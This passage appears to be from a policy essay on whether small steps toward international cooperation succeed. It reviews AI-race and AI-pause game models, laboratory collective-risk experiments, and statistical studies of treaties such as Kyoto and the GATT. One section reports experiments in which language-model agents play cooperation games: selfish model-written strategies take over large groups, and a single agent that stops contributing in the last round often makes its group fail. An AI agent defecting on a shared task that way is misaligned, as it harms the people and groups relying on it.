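Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. If the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, the cut also raises the chance of a disaster by the same tiny amount. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

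The formulas for e = 1 and μ = 2 give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually increase the danger, because each is less likely to win and so loses less on average by making its own victory riskier. Information about rivals is also dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to reduce its safety level to stay ahead. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

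Less hostility between teams considerably reduces the danger. With five teams, halving enmity to 0.5 lowers it from 60% to 20% if they know nothing about capability, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two cases. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can slightly reduce it if capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

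These results raise a concern about small agreements that mostly exchange information, because news that a rival is close could speed up a race. But the model deals with knowledge of capability. It does not cover sharing safety methods, or sharing evidence that a rival is keeping a promise, which repeated cooperation requires.

The model also gives governments no option to pause together. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. They tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that risks that accumulate over time could create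 conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state preferred to pause. They assume the winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Their formulas measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. When two equal rivals are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible and the loser gets nothing, both race if the harm is below about 1.6 times the benefit. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser would still enjoy 30% of the winner's benefit, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

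Higher stakes can help or hurt an AI agreement, because a larger shared danger makes pausing more attractive while a larger prize for the winner makes it less so. When rivals are unequal, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

### How long an AI pause could hold

An agreement to pause also has to deal with secret cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would probably make an AI agreement more stable. A country could still leave suddenly, but would find it harder to build a large lead before the other side responded.

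That response time may shrink even if both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. Both pause development but continue to add computing power. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it began cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it could put more computing power into its secret programme.

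In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, while the country left waiting gets 0.6. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating without being certain to detect it. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

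Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to find a violation sooner, which costs more. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the agreement holds for 18.9 months, until the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. At the original cost, a two-month delay in restarting after a violation is discovered would shorten the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

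More similar rivals would have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An AI agreement with fixed terms could therefore fail even if nobody broke it. Regular revision would help only if it made inspection cheaper, sped up the response or increased the gain from cooperating. Gan finds that if both sides also carried out verified safety research, the agreement would hold until month 25.5.

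These dates are not forecasts, since Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. Countries might also race each other even when a pause would hold. Gan's cost of monitoring leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. All these game-theory models of AI treat a country as a single decision-maker, although companies build the systems and elections can change what a government wants. Roussel and colleagues also assume that states decide only once, and they expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries.

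Whether an agreement holds depends largely on what a temporary lead is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenges the assumption that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. In one of Gan's calculations, a follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The follower then gains from cheating only if it can do something valuable with its lead before the leader passes it again.

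## Laboratory experiments on collective action and small steps

Experimenters test the predictions of game theory by paying people, usually students, to play simple games, and changing one rule at a time.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the game that many later studies copy, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, then saw what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, the students kept the money they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability they knew from the start.

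| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Average kept if nobody gave | Kept if everyone gave €2 a round | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Missing the target was sensible at a 10% risk, since students did better on average by keeping their money. The failures at a 90% risk are more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though reaching it was worth five times as much as giving nothing and everyone could see who was contributing.

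Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students and a 50% risk. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In some groups it took €2 a round from each player. In others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began choosing for themselves, three had €28 and three had €40. In half the groups of each kind, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

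Without announcements, 5 of 10 equal groups and 2 of 10 unequal ones reached the target. With announcements, 7 equal groups and 6 unequal ones did. Unequal groups usually succeeded when the rich players gave early. Rich players in successful groups gave an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should give more.

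These samples are small. If inequality made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as wide as 5 successes to 2 in that direction about one time in six. Tavoni's equal groups also did much better than Milinski's at the same 50% risk, perhaps because of the compulsory early contributions or perhaps by luck.

Later experiments complicate the findings on inequality but support those on communication. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players between €20 and €60 at a 90% risk, and found that poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that cooperative players who could share their mood and expectations were less likely to give up when their group fell behind, but that committed free riders did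 not change their behavior.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Everyone in these games knew how much money the group needed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), half of the 400 students did not. The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15, or in some versions a random sum between €10 and €20.

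Half the groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the number would be between 100 and 200, and that a computerised wheel would set it after they had paid. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge.

| | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and loss known** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
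| **Only the threshold known** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Only the loss known** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Neither known** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When a group is exactly on a known target, holding back one chip costs every member €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip past 100 raises the chance of avoiding the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the regular payment, but the chip may cost €1. Because the ten members together would gain €2 from it, they again face a prisoners' dilemma.

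With these payoffs, contributing an expensive chip is worthwhile only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and did find that cooperation held until the range exceeded a certain width. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it has removed most of the uncertainty about the threshold.

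When the threshold was uncertain, players most often bought exactly ten chips, probably all of the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones. This step was worthwhile, because if all ten group members took it, each would spend €1 and get back €5. But the group would then have only 100 chips, and its chance of avoiding the loss would still be zero. Governments muddling through on climate often act similarly, making the cuts that cost little and then stopping.

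*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Barrett and Dannenberg mention orbital debris as another hazard that may have an unknown threshold, beyond which collisions make an orbit unusable. AI may be similar, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it.

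### Whether reviewing pledges changes behaviour

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the main mechanism of the Paris Agreement. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. The threshold for a group's total contribution lay between 50 and 100 chips, and missing it cost every member €20. Groups set a target, members made pledges, and then everyone contributed in two stages.

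In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did so after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. With grading at the end, students contributed 19% more than without review, which lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but the increase in contributions fell just short of statistical significance. The other two versions of review had no significant effect on contributions.

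A group's success depended heavily on how many free riders it had. In the 6 groups that made catastrophe certain, an average of 1.7 of the five members gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had only one such member in total. Members who saw others free riding cut their own contributions in the second stage, so one or two people could spoil the whole group's result.

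Review may work better when members can reject a bad set of pledges. Another experiment used a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining model, in which pledges take effect only if everyone accepts them. This rule made groups more efficient in every setting tested, perhaps because cooperative players could find out without risk whether their partners would do their share. Under the Paris Agreement, a country's pledge stands whether or not other countries approve.

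### Growing groups and raising stakes slowly

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) tested whether a small group that cooperates can keep cooperating as it grows large. He used a weakest-link game in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 7 and earns an amount that depends on that number and the lowest number chosen in the group. Each player earns $0.90 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.30 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 loses $0.30.

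Group size strongly affects the outcome of this game. In earlier experiments that Weber collected, the lowest choice after five rounds was 7 in 86% of pairs, 18% of groups of three and none of the groups of six or more.

Weber began with pairs and added people, nearly always one at a time, until 12 were playing. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the results of all the earlier rounds. In three of these, everyone was still choosing 7 when the group reached 12, and two more groups kept the lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds. In three other sessions, newcomers had seen no earlier results, and the lowest choice fell to 1 every time. It also fell to 1 in all five groups that started with 12 people.

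Slow growth helped only when newcomers knew the group's record, and even then it often failed. Members of one group seemed to learn that the lowest choice fell by one whenever somebody joined, and some began lowering their own choices in advance. If an agreement weakens each time it admits a member, governments could likewise learn to expect the decline.

Economists in Beijing raised the stakes while keeping group size fixed. They put 256 people, mostly students, into groups of four. In each round, members decided whether to give a set number of points. If all four gave, each got back twice that number. If anyone refused, the others lost what they had given. The main comparison used 18 groups for each schedule of stakes.

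| Points required in rounds 1–6 | Points required in rounds 7–12 | Groups in which all four gave in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 17% |
| 2 | 14 | 33% |
| 2, rising by 2 each round to 12 | 14 | 61% |

Groups did much better when the difficulty rose in small steps than when it jumped suddenly after six easy successes. When the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups, people from the gradual groups were at first 12 percentage points more likely to give, but they gave less often once they found that their new partners did not reciprocate.

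This is the best experimental evidence for starting small, but the game was favourable because nobody can free-ride in a weakest-link problem. The experimenters also raised the stakes on a set schedule, whereas governments have to agree on every increase.

The evidence for small steps is weaker when people can gain by free-riding. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoners' dilemma twice and varied how much of the total stake came in the second round. Starting small gave the best overall result, but cooperation was low when the stake was high. Gradual change may also be the wrong remedy once cooperation has failed. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) found that a subsidy for contributing to a public good worked better when they introduced it all at once rather than gradually.

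In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied a coordination game without that temptation and found that raising the reward for coordinating helped groups recover from failure. Large increases worked no better than small ones, and groups mostly kept coordinating after the reward fell again. A temporary incentive may therefore be enough if countries gain by matching one another. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave their groups or merge them. In most of the experimental communities, small groups that had set a norm of full effort grew into large ones that cooperated well.

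Large groups hinder cooperation less when each contribution does some good by itself. R. Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams (1994) studied public-goods games in which each unit given returned a fixed amount to every member. Groups of 40 and 100 did at least as well as groups of 4 and 10. A unit that returns 0.3 to each member produces 1.2 in total in a group of four and 30 in a group of 100, which makes the result less surprising. Even so, a selfish player would give nothing in either group, so the participants cooperated more than the simplest theory predicts.

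### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) applied the same methods to AI races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online to play rival companies in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

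Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or half that in a tie. But a player who won or tied after using unsafe development might lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had used it. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. For players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

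The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks if both sides had just played safe, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate instead linked being ahead to taking more risks.

The payoffs help explain why a high maximum risk did not deter people. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player can expect about 99 points even in the most dangerous version, because the move wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% chance of losing everything. If both play unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7. A single unsafe move is therefore very tempting, and the rival's natural response is to copy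 it.

Unsafe play in the experiment endangered only the player who chose it, which limits what the results can show about AI. People might hold back more if their own recklessness could ruin everyone, or they might see less point in doing so if a rival could ruin them anyway.

### Games played by language models

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had five language models play Milinski's game, at first in groups of six copies of the same model. Milinski's students had reached the target more often when the risk was higher, but four of the models gave roughly a fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving could only cost them money.

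Several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but still gave about the same amount at every level. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less at zero risk. Only one, GPT-5.6 Luna, then gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. A group of models that always reaches the target may therefore be contributing equal shares by default, whatever the risk.

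Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write complete strategies, some from selfish instructions and some from public-spirited ones, then simulated users who copied whichever kind earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did poorly. Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population could favour fair-sharing models at moderate and high risk, but each of their games had only six players. In a game with 64 players, a single selfish strategy changes the outcome much less, so its user has a harder time seeing the damage.

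These studies are poor evidence about states because, unlike governments, the models did not adjust their choices to the stakes. The results will matter more if governments and companies let AI agents bargain on their behalf. When Huynh and colleagues put different models in the same group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made an otherwise successful group fail.

### From students to governments

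The participants in Beijing earned about $3 each, and a student who causes a simulated catastrophe loses only a little money. Higher stakes might make people more careful or more tempted to cheat. Comparisons between versions of a game are therefore a better guide to real treaties than success rates are. We can reasonably infer that raising stakes gradually helps in weakest-link problems, but we can't use the 61% success rate to predict how many gradual treaties will succeed.

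In the laboratory, the experimenter counts every contribution honestly and imposes the losses, whereas states have to arrange both for themselves. Governments expressed their Paris pledges in different terms, such as total emissions or emissions per unit of output, which Barrett and Dannenberg say makes their efforts hard to compare. Tavoni and colleagues warn that real climate damage will fall unequally and gradually, while their players faced a single loss at a known point. However, most of these games leave out tools that governments can use to encourage cooperation, such as trade penalties and payments to reluctant members.

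Unlike students in most of these games, governments also negotiate on behalf of other people. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, describes a version in which 18 players formed six "countries" of three. In Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), members of such groups elected representatives to decide for them and could vote them out after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who gave little and relied on others to make up the shortfall. Fairer players made up nearly all of it. Everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained most.

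An agreement can succeed despite tough negotiators if others can cover what they refuse to do. For example, smaller emitters can partly make up for a large one that cuts too little. Others cannot compensate in a weakest-link problem, because the outcome depends on the smallest contribution.

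## Statistical studies of what treaties achieve

Researchers cannot assign countries to treaties at random, so they compare members with non-members, or the same countries before and after they join. They then have to account for governments choosing which treaties to write and which to sign.

### What 53 treaties achieved

"International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects" (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to combine the existing evidence. The team published its method in advance in "International law's effects on health and its social determinants" (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016). A study qualified if it measured the effect of an international law on health or on anything that shapes health, including war, trade, pollution and human rights. At least two reviewers would screen each study independently.

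The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, according to Hoffman's Democracy Without Borders article *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of these evaluations, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and a few may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, was associated with less. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the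 diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

The team also tested whether four features made treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* show that little evidence supports this advice.

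| Subject | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade and finance** | 20 | 9 |
| **Environment** | 5 | 2 |
| **Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security** | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had any enforcement, and both were environmental. Anything else those two had in common could explain the result equally well. Five environmental treaties are also a very small sample. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) uses a database of 1,998 environmental treaties, but excludes 1,411 of them because important dates were missing.

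Another difficulty is that the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how easily an effect can be told from zero rather than how large it is. The Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A study finding that a treaty cut pollution by 30%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, would score 1.5. A study finding a cut of 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 points, would score 5, although the first treaty may have achieved far more. Similarly, "no measurable effect" may mean that a treaty failed or that the studies were too small to detect its success.

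Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. But governments may sign when they are about to change policy anyway, which would produce the same pattern even if the treaty had no effect.

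Newer work is somewhat more favourable. *Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies*, a review of 44 papers published up to mid-2024, finds that such provisions generally help the environment, depending on their design. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (2026), studied six international environmental organisations between 2008 and 2018. Fine-particle pollution fell in countries when the organisations working there got better at meeting their own objectives. Moving from the worst performance to the best lowered predicted pollution by only about 3%, from about 26.3 units to 25.5. Organisations with more independence from their member governments did better.

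### Good compliance with easy rules

In the early 1990s a group of scholars noticed that states nearly always keep their treaties, even when nobody enforces them. They concluded that violations usually come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and that advice and technical help work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that this record suffers from a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to write and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

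Their model of a tariff treaty shows why states might prefer shallow treaties. Without an agreement, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If governments can't or won't punish cheating that severely, they will sign a shallower treaty and comply with it.

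Downs and colleagues looked for deep agreements without enforcement among American arms treaties since 1945 and found few. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, required much more and had the worst compliance record. American aircraft carriers converted under it weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

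The later nuclear treaties are awkward cases for this argument. START, signed in 1991, cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that it is unclear how deep such cuts were, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons soon disappeared. That is reasonable for START, but the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if every demanding treaty that states obey is taken to require only what they already wanted to do.

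Nobody has measured depth across a large random sample of treaties, because that would require estimating what each treaty's members would have done without it. Counts of legal features are a rough substitute. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found in a random sample from the UN's treaty collection that only about half had any provision for settling disputes. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), working from a list of nearly 700 environmental agreements, note that many treaties pair explicit and ambitious goals with little legal obligation. Shallow agreements are therefore probably very common, but there is no reliable estimate of what percentage of treaties are shallow.

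### Would members have acted anyway?

Economists and political scientists have tried to separate a treaty's effects from what its members already intended to do. An early dispute concerned an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to restrict these payments. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged countries to accept it only once they were ready to comply. When she allowed for this, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had looked similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found that accepting it made a difference.

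Researchers have studied the Kyoto Protocol statistically more than most treaties, because it set emission targets for some countries and not others. One technique, the synthetic control method, estimates what a country with a target would have emitted without it, using a weighted average of countries that had none. Suppose that before Kyoto, France's emissions closely followed a mixture of 60% country A and 40% country B, neither of which later had a target. If emissions afterwards reach 110 in A and 100 in B, the estimate for France without a target is 106. If France actually emits 101, the estimated effect is a cut of 5. Researchers then repeat the exercise for countries without targets. If they find gaps of 5 there too, the French gap could easily be due to chance.

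*The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions* applied this method to seven large countries and ruled out a zero effect only for Great Britain. That result is doubtful because Britain was replacing coal with gas for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, added data from American states, which had no targets, and found very little evidence that Kyoto cut carbon dioxide in the major emitters.

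Other studies reached a different conclusion. *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol* (Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka, 2020) matched industrialised members with similar countries outside that group and compared how each changed over time. It found that the members had lower emissions and, in the long run, lower economic output. Nada Maamoun (2019), using a variant of the synthetic control method, estimated that members with targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without Kyoto.

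Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr also found that Kyoto targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%. To separate the effect of the targets from countries' prior intentions, they used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tends to go with accepting a target but should not itself affect emissions. Most importantly, they found that countries with targets imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, and the total emissions from what their people consumed did not fall.

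These studies disagree partly because Kyoto gave targets to nearly every rich country, which left few similar countries to compare them with. In Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun says the world would have been worse off without the treaty. In Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful*, Winkler thinks any reductions were minimal. Their estimates differ less than their verdicts. Plausible estimates of the reduction in emissions range from nothing to several per cent within the members' borders, and are lower for the world as a whole if production moved abroad. Kyoto was more demanding than most environmental treaties, so these results are discouraging for anyone who thinks minimal coordination is good enough.

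### Whether demanding treaties lose members

Game theorists expect demanding treaties to attract fewer countries. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They estimated how the presence of certain features affected the number of ratifications by 2006, controlling for the treaty's age and subject.

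| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| **Specific numerical targets** | −30% |
| **Monitoring** | No significant change |
| **Enforcement** | No significant change |
| **Procedure for settling disputes** | +29% |
| **Aid available to all members** | +79% |
| **Aid for developing countries** | +648% |

A treaty that would otherwise attract 100 countries would attract about 70 if it set numerical targets, and about 90 if it also had a procedure for settling disputes. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments need not always weaken a treaty to get wide participation.

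That reading of the figures is too optimistic. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement provisions in environmental treaties may have little force in practice, in which case they would not deter countries from joining. Their count also treats every ratifying country alike. Kyoto had specific targets and 109 ratifications in their data, but developing countries could ratify it without accepting a target. The very large figure for aid may partly reflect reverse causation, since negotiators who want nearly every country to join are more likely to offer money. The data also leave out failed negotiations, as any list of treaties does.

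*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade rules, reports that the few other tests comparing agreements have also found little support for a trade-off between depth and wide participation. In theory, the paper notes, there is reason to expect no trade-off when each member can set its own level of commitment, because a reluctant country then doesn't hold the others back. Pledge and review lets members do this, so wide participation in such an agreement reveals very little about its depth.

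### Whether shallow treaties deepen

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best example of an agreement that grew. Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate that the average tariff of its main participants was about 22% in 1947. Governments cut it to around 5% by the end of the 1990s through eight rounds of bargaining over almost fifty years.

Downs and colleagues attribute the deepening to enforcement. Under the GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects. European governments similarly strengthened their common court as they integrated further. However, the timing fits this argument only loosely, because much of the fall in tariffs came before 1995. Throughout, members could withdraw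 their own tariff cuts from a partner that cheated. Climate treaties offer no punishment that targets the offending country as well.

George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom studied environmental agreements in "The Transformational Model of International Regime Design" (2000). Some diplomats had begun with broad membership and weak duties, expecting the members' preferences to change as they worked together. The study found little evidence that this strategy produced deeper cooperation than starting with a more committed group. Its sample was small, and governments may choose the strategy for the hardest problems, which would make the strategy look less effective than it is. Still, those who defend a weak agreement because they expect it to deepen bear the burden of proof.

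### Small steps and sudden jumps

Researchers can also test incrementalism without judging whether any treaty succeeded. If policymakers make small adjustments each time, in response to many separate pressures, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve, with most of them modest and almost none huge.

Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues tested this in "A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets" (2009), using yearly changes in public spending by category in several Western democracies. Spending in most categories barely changed in a typical year, but very large increases and cuts were far more common than a bell curve would predict. This fat-tailed pattern held in presidential and parliamentary systems, but was weaker in local governments than in national ones.

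Suppose one government adjusts its budget steadily every year, while another makes small changes in 95% of years and changes typically ten times as large in the other 5%. Both budgets have the same overall variability, with a standard deviation of about 4.9%.

| Size of the yearly change | Steady government | Mostly calm government |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 2%** | 32% of years | 65% of years |
| **Between 5% and 15%** | 30% of years | 3% of years |
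| **Over 20%** | 1 year in 24,000 | 1 year in 63 |

The second government looks more incremental than the first in most years, but it makes drastic changes within a working lifetime. Its turbulent years account for about a third of the total change in its budget. Fat tails therefore count against pure incrementalism, the idea that nearly all change comes from small steps. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the pattern to friction. Officials have limited attention and institutions resist change, so problems build up until the pressure overcomes the resistance.

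Pooling programmes also produces fat tails if some are more volatile than others, so fat tails do not prove that explanation. Small categories also tend to have large percentage changes, since a grant that goes from £1 million to £2 million has doubled.

International organisations should show even more friction than national governments, because so many members have to agree. In "Stability and Change in International Policy-Making" (2018), Magnus Lundgren, Theresa Squatrito and Jonas Tallberg sorted by subject what five general-purpose organisations adopted from 1980 to 2015, and measured how each subject's share changed from year to year. They found the same mixture of long stability and occasional bursts. These shares measure how an organisation divides its attention, which can shift sharply without any member changing its behaviour, so they are better evidence about agendas than about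 depth.

A short record is especially misleading when changes follow this pattern. In the example, an observer who watched the mostly calm government for three years would have an 86% chance of seeing no turbulent year, and after twenty years the chance would still be 36%. The record of international coordination on frontier AI covers only a few years, which is too short to show how often large changes come.

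### From treaties to informal agreements

Governments have begun to write fewer treaties. Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters reported in "When Structures Become Shackles" (2014) that countries had deposited about 35 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. Informal bodies have multiplied over the same period. Charles Roger estimated in 2020 that organisations without a founding treaty, such as the G20, made up roughly a third of the intergovernmental organisations in operation.

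Part of the decline in new treaties may be harmless, because many subjects already have a treaty that members can amend. Informal agreements are much harder to count than treaties. The UN Charter requires governments to register their treaties, but no such rule covers a joint statement or a memorandum between two agencies. An apparent boom in informal agreements may therefore partly reflect better searching.

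Hoffman's synthesis covers only binding law, so it can't show whether informal agreements do better or worse than binding ones. Studies of single agreements offer only weak evidence on this question. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, four years after governments adopted it. Most informants in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Informants had said much the same eleven months after its adoption.

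## The climate record from 1992 to 2026

Governments have taken mostly small steps on climate change for 34 years, so climate is the longest of the three tests of whether such steps add up to substantial progress. They also tried binding targets but gave them up.

### From binding targets to national pledges

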